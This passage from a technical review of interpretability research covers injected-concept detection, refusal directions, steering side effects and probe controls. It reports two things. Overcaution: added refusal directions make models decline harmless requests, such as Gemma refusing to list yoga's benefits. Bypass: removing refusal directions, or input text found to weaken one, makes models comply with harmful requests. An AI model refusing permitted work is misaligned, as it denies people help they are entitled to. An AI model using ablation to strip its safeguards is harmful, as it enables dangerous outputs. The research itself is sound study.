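Macar and colleagues call these earlier features *evidence carriers*. They selected features that become more active with stronger injections, correlate with detection and identification, and write in directions that suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of features meet these criteria, with the most in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to generic elements of text, such as interjections.

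### Testing the gates

In the main test, Macar and colleagues injected a concept and reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection. They call this ablation, although it turns the suppressed gates back on. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while the model's ability to name the concept when told it had detected one fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into a run without an injection raised detection to at most 25.1%. The gates are therefore responsible for much of the detection, but suppressing them without an injection only partly reproduces it.

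Part of this result follows from how the gates were chosen, since restoring the 200 features that push hardest towards "no" should produce more "no" answers whatever the injection did. More surprisingly, returning the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" to their normal values did not meaningfully change detection, and copying their injected values into a normal run produced almost no detections. This suggests that the scores do not guarantee an effect.

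The null result is evidence against a simple version of the confound, in which an injection activates features that write "yes". It doesn't rule out a "yes" component in the injected vector, because that component can reach the output without passing through any MLP feature. A push towards "yes" can apparently still help once an injection has weakened the "no". Macar and colleagues trained a constant vector to improve detection, and it contained a general "YES" direction. It raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without adding false positives.

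The gates also respond more consistently to the strength of an injection than to whatever makes a concept detectable.

| Gate | Correlation with injection strength | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked, layer 45 | −0.851 | −0.228 |
| Another in layer 45 | −0.617 | −0.326 |
| One in layer 50 | −0.872 | −0.271 |

A general disturbance could still explain part of these figures. A gate that falls with almost any strong injection explains why the default answer can fail, but not why the model always detects "garlic" and never detects "silk". That difference presumably comes from the earlier features, or from many gates acting together.

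The evidence for the earlier features is weaker. Returning all of them to normal roughly doubled the activity of the highest-ranked gate in six example concepts, but Macar and colleagues had selected these features partly because they suppress gates. Their effect on detection was gradual. It took 441,000 features to lower the detection rate from 38.6% to 13.8%, whereas fewer than 200 gates had a larger effect. Copying all the earlier features into a normal run raised detection only to about 10.5%. These results fit a mechanism that adds up many small pieces of evidence, but changing 441,000 features at once can't show what each one contributes.

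Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism only in versions of Gemma3-27B, mainly because suitable transcoders existed for it. The upside-down V was much weaker in the base model, which they take as evidence that later training develops the gates. They used transcoders trained on the chat model for both models, so a poorer fit to the base model may explain some of the difference. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had no meaningful effect in the base model, and this result does not depend on transcoders.

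Zou and colleagues avoided transcoders by working with the models' own attention heads. In all three of their models, they found 32 middle-layer heads that affected whether the model reported a position. Returning these heads to their normal outputs made the model answer "none" more often, even when later heads still carried the position. These heads resemble the gates in Gemma3-27B, but in that model no individual attention head seemed to matter and most of the effect came from the MLPs. Attention has to carry the position to the final token in Zou and colleagues' task, so the two studies may have found different mechanisms.

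## How many directions are there, and are they independent?

Fully explaining a behaviour may take more than one direction. Researchers have studied the number needed most closely for refusal, and their answers range from one to more than five. Much of the disagreement arises because they count different things. For example, the number of directions that can change a behaviour may be far larger than the number of projections it depends on.

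### The single refusal direction

The dispute began in 2024 with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and answered most of 100 harmless ones. Removing one difference-in-means direction made them much less likely to refuse the harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, so the edit had not simply broken the models.

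"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" selects each model's direction from many candidates according to how well it did on both tests. The paper describes the result as an existence proof. It establishes that at least one such direction exists, but not that other directions would fail. The paper also notes that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, since the requests it compares differ in all three.

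Later work tried to separate harm from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction in the tokens of the request and a refusal direction in the tokens after it. Some prompts stopped the model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful. If a model's representation of harm leads to refusal, both directions will control refusal, but as two stages of one process.

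### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that many directions control refusal. They used gradient descent to search for these directions. Adding more of such a direction should make the model steadily more likely to refuse, and removing it should make the model answer requests it had refused, while keeping its answers to harmless requests the same.

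They then searched for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the vectors b are perpendicular and have length one. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two positive axes. The definition excludes negative amounts because a backward push along one vector could cancel a forward push along another.

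Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions became weaker as the cones gained dimensions, especially in smaller models.

A cone found only by adding directions would be weak evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction. If refusal depends on a single projection w·h, then adding any direction with a positive projection onto w makes refusal more likely, and half of all directions have a positive projection. But perpendicular directions can't all be close to w. The squares of their cosines with w add up to at most 1, so among five of them, at least one has a cosine of 0.45 or less and must be added at more than twice the length to have the same effect as w. A single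 projection could therefore also explain why the weakest directions get worse in larger cones.

Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding one, because removal has no effect unless the activation has a relevant component along that direction. But several directions can pass this test too, even when the behaviour depends on a single projection. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y exceeds 4, harmful requests produce the activation (3, 3), and harmless ones produce (0, 0). Removing either coordinate from (3, 3) leaves a sum of 3, so the model stops refusing. Adding 5 to either coordinate of (0, 0) makes it refuse. Every direction between the two axes also passes both tests, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though refusal depends only on x + y.

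### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Perpendicular directions in a cone don't necessarily work independently. Removing one of them leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers. Suppose the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 4). If an experimenter sets the first coordinate to zero beforehand, the activation is (0, 1) and stays (0, 1), so the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 4.

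Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

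cos(h, λ) = cos(h₋μ, λ) and cos(h, μ) = cos(h₋λ, μ)

where h is the normal activation and h₋μ is the activation when μ has been absent from the start. In other words, removing either direction leaves the other as strongly expressed as before.

The cosine is a slightly misleading measure of this, because removing a direction also shortens the activation. For example, removing the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (0, 4), which raises the cosine with the second axis from 0.8 to 1 even though the second coordinate is still 4. The distortion is small when the removed direction accounts for little of the activation's length.

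To find independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues repeated their search with a penalty for any change in these cosines at the last token of harmful requests. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions already found. They found several that reduced refusal far more than random vectors did, but the effect declined as they looked for more. They suggest that the extra constraints made the search harder, or that the models have only a limited number of such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together had more effect than removing one, and removing four or more had more effect than removing the difference in means.

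This is good evidence that the difference in means is not the sole explanation. If refusal depended only on the projection onto that direction, removing another direction without changing the projection could not reduce refusal. The main weakness is that the search enforced independence only at the last token, while the removal affected every token.

Given this evidence, refusal could still depend on a single projection onto some other w. In the example where refusal depends on x + y, the two coordinates are independent as long as later layers do not mix them, yet refusal depends only on their sum. A sum would also explain why removing several directions has more effect than removing one, and why each new direction tends to contribute less. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms, which may well be true of how the model computes it. To show that refusal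 depends on more than one number, they would also need evidence that the contributions are not just summed. For instance, they could estimate each direction's contribution separately, then check whether mixtures with the same predicted total produce different refusal rates.

They also tested whether the first independent direction affects the model's behaviour when nobody edits the activations. They found input text that weakened the direction, and the model then complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as often as when they removed the direction. But they had chosen the text partly because it produced compliance, so the weakened direction may not have been the cause. As they acknowledge, they also trained all their directions to produce the same target replies, which may have prevented the search from finding more varied mechanisms.

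### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they can't open an attachment or the question is incomplete. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, unsupported requests, requests that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

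In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between the kinds' directions.

A cosine of 0.5 between two kinds of refusal can arise from the method even if they share no common refusal component. For 10 of the 11 kinds, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation for benign requests, which they drew from the same pool each time. Suppose two kinds of refusal and the benign requests have the averages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which share no component. Subtracting the benign average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine is 0.5. Any three averages that are equally far apart give the same result.

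The effects of adding the directions were much more alike than the directions themselves. Whichever direction Joad and colleagues added, increasing its strength made the model refuse more of both the harmful and the benign requests. They describe this as one shared control knob. We would expect this if all 11 directions had a positive projection onto a single w, since each would then move the model along the same curve, though at different rates.

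At the strengths in their main comparison, however, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and benign requests under every direction, and any two directions will look alike when a model refuses nearly everything. Their results for weaker steering of Llama 3 8B are more informative. At a strength of 1, the 11 directions produced refusal rates of 30% to 34% on benign requests and 46% to 60% on harmful ones. The directions for incomplete requests and inappropriate topics both produced 30% on benign requests, but 46% and 60% respectively on harmful ones, so they may not lie on the same curve. With only 100 requests of each type and 11 directions to choose from, this gap could also be due to chance.

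The directions differed more in how the model refused. For each direction, Joad and colleagues had another language model classify the replies to 25 harmful requests. The table gives the most common type of reply and its share for four of the directions.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | Lack of capability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
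| Unsupported requests | Lack of capability, 100% | Missing information, 40% | Lack of capability, 84% |
| Incomplete requests | Missing information, 76% | Missing information, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Hate speech | Safety, 72% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |

In Gemma, the style of refusal usually matched the source of the direction, though the match was weaker in the other two models. Whether a model refuses may therefore depend on one projection while how it refuses depends on others, much as a model can detect that a concept was injected without identifying which one.

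Removing a direction gave different results from adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds nearly disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and other non-safety requests. Refusal therefore does not depend only on the safety direction, because removing it would then have left the same refusal rate for every kind of request.

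Joad and colleagues also computed a single direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal. Removing it eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals in a combined test set, depending on the model. Removing the safety direction eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals in the same set, which is hard to reconcile with the near disappearance of safety refusals. The result for the mixed direction suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a large component, but up to 30% of refusals remained.

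Joad and colleagues explain the shared effect with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all 11 kinds. Joad and colleagues interpret these shared features as a common core of refusal features.

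This overlap may be exaggerated. Few features are active at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may have distinguished the two sets. The rest of each list would then be features tied at zero, which could easily be the same ones every time. The steering experiments used only the top ten features.

Another of their comparisons casts doubt on the name "refusal direction". They computed the difference in means between benign requests that the model had wrongly refused and benign requests that it had answered. Both sets are harmless, so the resulting direction should reflect refusal more than harm. Its cosine with the usual direction, which compares refused harmful requests with answered benign ones, was only about 0.10. The usual direction may therefore mostly represent harmfulness, as Arditi and colleagues suspected.

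*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes substantially more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations for wrongly refused requests than for refused harmful ones. The model may have more ways of refusing by mistake, or the wrongly refused requests may be more varied. Variance along a direction is also not evidence that refusal depends on that direction.

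### One dimension or more than five?

Wang and colleagues asked how many dimensions it takes to control refusal. They define the *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour as the smallest number t for which a t-dimensional subspace can reliably induce and suppress it. Control should improve as the subspace grows to t dimensions, and adding more should make little difference. They tested subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

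For refusal of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models. Different extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. Wang and colleagues consider these results consistent with both the single direction reported by Arditi and colleagues and the many directions reported by Wollschläger and colleagues.

They contrast this with "general" refusal, which in their experiments means obeying an instruction to refuse every request. To find its directions, they paired each harmless question with a refusal and with an answer, then compared the activations at the end of the two texts. Even five dimensions did not control it reliably. Removing them was ineffective in all four test conditions in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made much of the text incoherent.

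The success with one dimension proves that one is enough, but the failure with five rules out only the five that were tested. Wang and colleagues took the general directions from completed replies, so these may represent the presence of a refusal in the text rather than the decision to refuse. The Llama tests support this suspicion. In two of the four conditions, the model had no instruction to refuse everything, yet removing the general subspace still failed, although removing one dimension from the safety comparison had worked. Better directions for general refusal might need fewer than five dimensions.

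The refusal studies conflict less than their titles suggest. One direction can be enough to control refusal of harmful requests even if many such directions exist. The results on other refusals concern different behaviours, since Joad and colleagues studied requests that the model cannot or should not answer, while Wang and colleagues told the model to refuse. A stronger claim, that refusal depends only on the difference-in-means direction, would conflict with the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found and with the non-safety refusals that survived in Joad and colleagues' experiment.

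No study has yet established how the subspaces found by different methods relate to one another. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) reports multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3 reasoning models as well, but leaves this question to future work.

### When different vectors look equivalent

Treating every vector that changes the behaviour as a separate cause can overcount directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that there are countless equivalent steering vectors, partly by comparing a vector v with v + u, where u is a random perpendicular vector. If u has no effect, v + u works because it contains v. Showing that u is a second cause would require adding u alone and seeing the behaviour change.

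The length of u also matters. The main test used a u of length one, but another test made u as long as v and measured how far the next-token logits moved. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding v moved the logits by 44 to 113 units, depending on the trait, and adding u to v moved them by a further 41 to 118. A random vector of this length therefore has a large effect on the logits, even if it has little effect on the trait that v controls.

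Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. In Qwen, the logits for v were 0.67 to 0.73 times as far from those for v + u as from those for a random vector of the same length. The lengths alone would produce this ratio. The vectors v and v + u are one length of v apart, while v and an unrelated random vector are about √2 lengths apart. If the logits move in proportion to the change in the activation, the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever v represents. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so length does not explain all of them.

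Their comparison of two extraction methods also lacks an unsteered baseline. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This would be striking if both vectors had strongly changed the sentiment, but two vectors that had little effect would also produce similar outputs.

### Similar directions with different effects

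Researchers often use the cosine between two steering vectors to judge whether the vectors will have similar effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using 67 behaviours and three models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each direction that reliably changed its target behaviour, they steered the model at several strengths and had a language model score the replies for all 67 behaviours.

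Steering with one behaviour's direction had a statistically significant side effect on another behaviour in between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested. The cosine between the two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several adjusted versions of the cosine explained 23%. Directions with a higher cosine to the refusal direction did not increase refusal more, so a low cosine to a safety direction is no evidence that a steering vector is safe.

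Part of the problem is that the cosine between two directions is a single number, while the side effects can depend on which direction is steered. Among pairs where each direction significantly affected the other's behaviour, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

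A steering vector and the readout of a behaviour can point in different directions, so the cosine between two steering vectors may not predict how steering towards one behaviour affects the other. Suppose behaviour A has the steering vector (1, 0) and depends on the projection onto (1, −1), while behaviour B has the steering vector (0, 1) and depends on the projection onto (1, 1). Each vector increases its own behaviour, and the cosine between them is zero. Steering towards A also increases B, because (1, 0) has a positive projection onto (1, 1). Steering towards B reduces A, because (0, 1) has a negative projection onto (1, −1).

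Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by treating the two roles separately. They trained a linear map to predict how a steering vector changes by a later layer, then compared the result with a probe for the other behaviour. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time.

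They also found that many distinct directions had overlapping effects. A single pattern, which mostly separates elaborate replies from terse ones, explained about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. The effective number of dimensions was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling the table. Counting distinct steering vectors would therefore greatly overestimate the number of different ways steering changed the model's behaviour.

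### Different vectors, one later direction

Vectors that differ at one layer may also become similar at a later one. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when a concept had been injected and to name it. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false positives.

They then tracked the effects of 18 new concepts through the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they took the difference between the activations with and without an injection, and compared it with a shared "detection direction", the average difference at layer 41 for the training concepts. The cosine between the two was about 0.2 at layer 28, where they injected the concepts, and rose steadily to about 0.75 at layer 41. At that layer, more than half of the squared length of each difference lay along the shared direction.

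To test whether this transformation affects detection, they fitted a matrix A and a constant vector b so that Av + b predicts the change at layer 41 from the injected vector v. Adding the predicted change directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from a normal injection. Adding the original concept vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, and random noise of the same length gave 0.309. The transformation between the layers therefore matters for detection.

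Counting the vectors at layer 28 would suggest many ways to trigger detection, but they could all depend on one projection. If detection depends on w·h at layer 41, the formula gives

w·(Av + b) = (Aᵀw)·v + w·b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The last term is constant, so detection also depends on one projection at layer 28, onto the direction Aᵀw. This assumes that the formula holds for all injected vectors. It can't hold for very small ones, because an injection of zero causes no change, whereas the formula predicts a change of b. If b reflects a response that any of these injections causes, then v and −v might both trigger detection. Testing the opposite vectors would help settle this.

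The fine-tuned Gemma detector responded to direction, not just to disturbance. When tested on vectors of equal length from several extraction methods, it detected at least 64% of those whose cosine with the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% of those whose cosine was below 0.3. It also rejected 94% of random vectors, but its training had included random vectors as a separate case, so this is weak evidence of how an ordinary model would respond. Cosine predicted detection well here because it compared new vectors with those used to train the detector.

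### Features that cannot be split

None of these ways of counting establishes whether a feature is inherently multi-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that does not depend on the choice of axes. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways:

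- The parts are statistically independent, so knowing one says nothing about the other. In symbols, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might roughly satisfy this.
- The feature is a mixture of separate cases that never occur together, with b fixed at zero in one of them. An example is a representation of dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it in either way. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how close a feature comes to splitting in each way. The first measure is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, which is zero if the parts are independent. The second is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around zero along some direction.

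Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which does not split into two independent directions. Suppose the seven days are equally common and equally spaced on a perfect circle, with one axis through Monday. The position along the other axis identifies the day exactly, and the position along the Monday axis narrows it down to one or two days. The two positions therefore share about 1.95 bits of information, and rotating the axes cannot reduce this. The days are not a mixture either, because no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points.

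Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping similar features from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on their combined measure. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. In its circle of days, phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell closer to Sunday, so positions between the days were meaningful too.

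The models were tested on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, to see whether they use the circles. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, although it has the circle, so having the representation is not enough to do the task.

One experiment on Mistral and Llama moved the activation at the day's token to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The result shows that the plane carries enough information for the task. It doesn't rule out another copy of that information in the models, because the averaging would have erased any copy elsewhere in the same activation.

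They also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so the points that produced each answer formed a wedge. If the answer had depended on a single projection, those points would have formed parallel strips. This is more direct evidence against a single direction than the shape of the circle, because it tests how the model uses the activation.

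Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is statistical and does not involve interventions. An irreducible feature can still affect a particular behaviour through one direction. If a model only had to say whether a day falls on a weekend, a single projection would be enough, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle. Both have a projection of 0.90 onto the direction halfway between them, while the other five days have projections of 0.22 or less. Conversely, two independent coordinates form a reducible feature, but a behaviour that occurs only when both exceed 1 depends on both of them.

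## Does a richer predictor show that one direction is not enough?

Many features, or a nonlinear probe, can predict a behaviour better than a single projection does for reasons unrelated to the number of directions that decide the behaviour. Researchers sometimes treat such a result as evidence of a richer mechanism, reasoning that if the projection decided the behaviour, nothing else should predict it better. This argument is attractive because it requires only activations and a record of what the model did, without any interventions.

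### Three predictors of detection

Macar and colleagues compared three ways of predicting how often Gemma3-27B detects each of 500 injected concepts. The simplest used only the concept vector's projection onto the difference in means between detected and undetected concepts. The second used ridge regression on the whole concept vector. The richest used ridge regression on the activity of 4,500 transcoder features in layers 38 to 61, after the injection at layer 37. They tested each method on concepts left out of the fit, measuring how much of the variance in detection rates it explained and how well it separated detected from undetected concepts.

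| Predictor | Explained variance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference in means | 0.309 | 0.822 |
| Whole concept vector | 0.444 | 0.857 |
| 4,500 later features | 0.624 | 0.898 |

They take the result as a sign that detection involves a higher-dimensional, nonlinear computation on top of the injected vectors.

Ridge regression, like the difference in means, predicts each concept's rate from one projection, w·v, so the rise from 0.309 to 0.444 is not evidence that more than one direction is needed. It shows only that the difference in means was not the best direction.

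The rise to 0.624 is harder to interpret. For a fixed prompt, only the injected vector differs between concepts, so it determines every later feature. The features therefore can't contain any information about detection that the vector lacks, but they can hold that information in a form that is easier for a regression to use. The model may have produced that form by combining several directions, as Macar and colleagues believe, but it could also have applied a nonlinear function to the vector's projection onto a single direction.

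For example, suppose the model reports a thought whenever w·v exceeds zero, and the projections follow a bell curve centred on zero. The projection then fully determines detection, but a straight line fitted to it explains only 64% of the variance, because a line can't follow the jump in detection rate from 0 to 100%. A feature later in the model that switches on at the threshold would explain all of the variance. Gemma's detection rate does follow an S-shaped curve along the main direction, so some of the features' advantage could arise this way.

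The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how a predictor ranks the concepts, and a monotone f preserves their ranking. The features beat ridge regression by only 0.041 in AUC. The AUC is also clearer evidence than the explained variance that detection doesn't depend only on the projection onto the difference in means. If it did, the projection's AUC and its rank correlation with the detection rates would both be close to 1 for any monotone f, but they are 0.822 and about 0.6.

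### Too few concepts to find the direction

Ridge regression may also score poorly because, as in the swap experiments, there are too few concepts to determine w well. With 30-fold cross-validation, each fit uses about 483 concepts in 5,376 dimensions. Suppose that one direction determines a score exactly and that the vectors vary equally in every direction. The best-fitting vector of minimum length then recovers only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the training vectors, and it explains on average 483/5,376, or 9%, of the variance in new cases. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the score was mostly nonlinear.

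Real concept vectors are easier to work with because they vary much more in some directions than in others. After Macar and colleagues scaled them to equal length, a single direction accounted for 18.4% of their variance and had a cosine of 0.97 with the difference in means. A regression can estimate the weight on such a direction well from 500 concepts, but it will still mostly miss directions in which the vectors vary little.

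A learning curve, which plots the score on new cases against the number of training examples, would help distinguish a direction that the regression missed from a nonlinear mechanism. In the example with equal variation, doubling the number of concepts doubles the explained variance. If ridge regression on 2,000 concepts came close to the features' score, estimation error would explain most of the gap. If its curve levelled off well below that score, and a monotone function of the projection did no better, a single direction would be much less plausible.

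Ridge regression may also have had slightly less training data. The paper reports the same 0.444 from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 400 concepts at a time, so the two scores may come from different splits.

Even a perfect predictor could not explain the noise in the measured rates. The two groups' average detection rates, 66.1% and 8.8%, imply a variance between concepts of at least 0.08, while the sampling error from 100 trials per concept adds about 0.0015. A perfect predictor would therefore explain about 98% of the variance. With 10 trials per concept, it might have explained as little as 84%.

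Even the 4,500 features fall about 0.36 short of the ceiling, twice their lead over ridge regression. Some of this shortfall may arise because they leave out the attention layers and all but the last token of the prompt, but much of it is probably estimation error, since they too outnumber the concepts. Estimation error could easily explain the smaller gap between the two regressions as well. The comparison is consistent with a mechanism that has several directions, but it adds little to the evidence from opposite vectors.

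### Linear and nonlinear probes at the same layer

A fairer test trains a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and scores both on the same new cases, so depth can't favour either. *Refit the Probe* (2026) made this kind of comparison on models trained to track formal structures such as nested brackets. A probe with a hidden layer did slightly better than a linear one in models trained with one kind of supervision (0.969 against 0.961 in a transformer), but generally did worse in models trained with another kind (0.525 against 0.560). The paper concludes that its main result does not come from restricting the probe to be linear. The lower scores also show that a more flexible probe can do worse than a simpler one, presumably because it has more parameters to estimate.

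The linear and nonlinear probes need equal training as well as equal data. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how accessible an answer is at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the activation and checks whether the right token ranks first. The logit lens involves no training. For the nonlinear measure, Billa trained a small network to correct the activation before the same matrix is applied. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was right 28% of the time at its best layer and the trained network 100%. Billa treats a large gap as a sign that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly, but such a gap could also arise because only the network was trained.

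Training could explain much of this gap. A tuned lens, which applies a trained linear correction, raised accuracy on the geography questions at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%. This linear method closed more than half of the gap at that layer, even though Billa trained it on general text and not on geography questions. Some of the network's 100% accuracy may also be memorisation, because Billa's formula for it, as written, averages over all the prompts, including the 80% used for training.

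### Control tasks

Testing on new sentences does not fully prevent memorisation, because many of the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. If "dog" was assigned "verb", it had that label in every training and test sentence. Grammar does not predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

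| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on random labels, so its advantage on tagging is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer sentences made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method of limiting a probe, did not reliably help.

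On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the best nonlinear probe kept part of its lead over the simpler bilinear one after both were adjusted for selectivity. The lead fell from 4.9 points with default settings to 1.8. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies the idea to modern language models and subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's. It takes a negative difference as a sign that the extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes, the difference would be −21.5. But the nonlinear probe was no worse at the real task, so a negative difference is a sign that the probe could have memorised its answers, but doesn't establish that it did.

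Control accuracy also depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompting method reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe itself. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, even if its final accuracy is high.

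*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, but recent studies use different kinds of random labels, which test different things. *Refit the Probe* shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes only matched the accuracy achievable from position alone. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the real probes' success. Shuffling this way can't measure memorisation, though, because no probe can predict random labels for inputs it has never seen. Hewitt and Liang's control can measure it because the same random labels recur in the test data.

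Shuffling labels within groups can also show whether a probe does more than recognise the group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's chain of thought. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

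A similar control would suit concept injection. The 500 concepts come from 20 categories, and the concepts that Gemma detects most often tend to be concrete and distinctive. The later features may predict detection well partly because they make the category easier to recognise. Shuffling detection rates within each category would measure how well each predictor can do using category alone. Another option is to test the predictors on categories left out of training, much as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does with types of scenario.

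### Reading without control

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the activations contain the information. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether a model uses a distinction that can be read from its activations along one direction. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open, and computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. On 756 new pairs, the settled version had the higher projection onto this direction 91.1% of the time. On the prompts that asked the model to place a bet or choose an investment risk, it did so 80.6% of the time.

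The projection also appeared to predict behaviour. A rise of one standard deviation in the projection went with a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompt, such as its subject and the size of the amounts, this difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in the bet was only 0.07.

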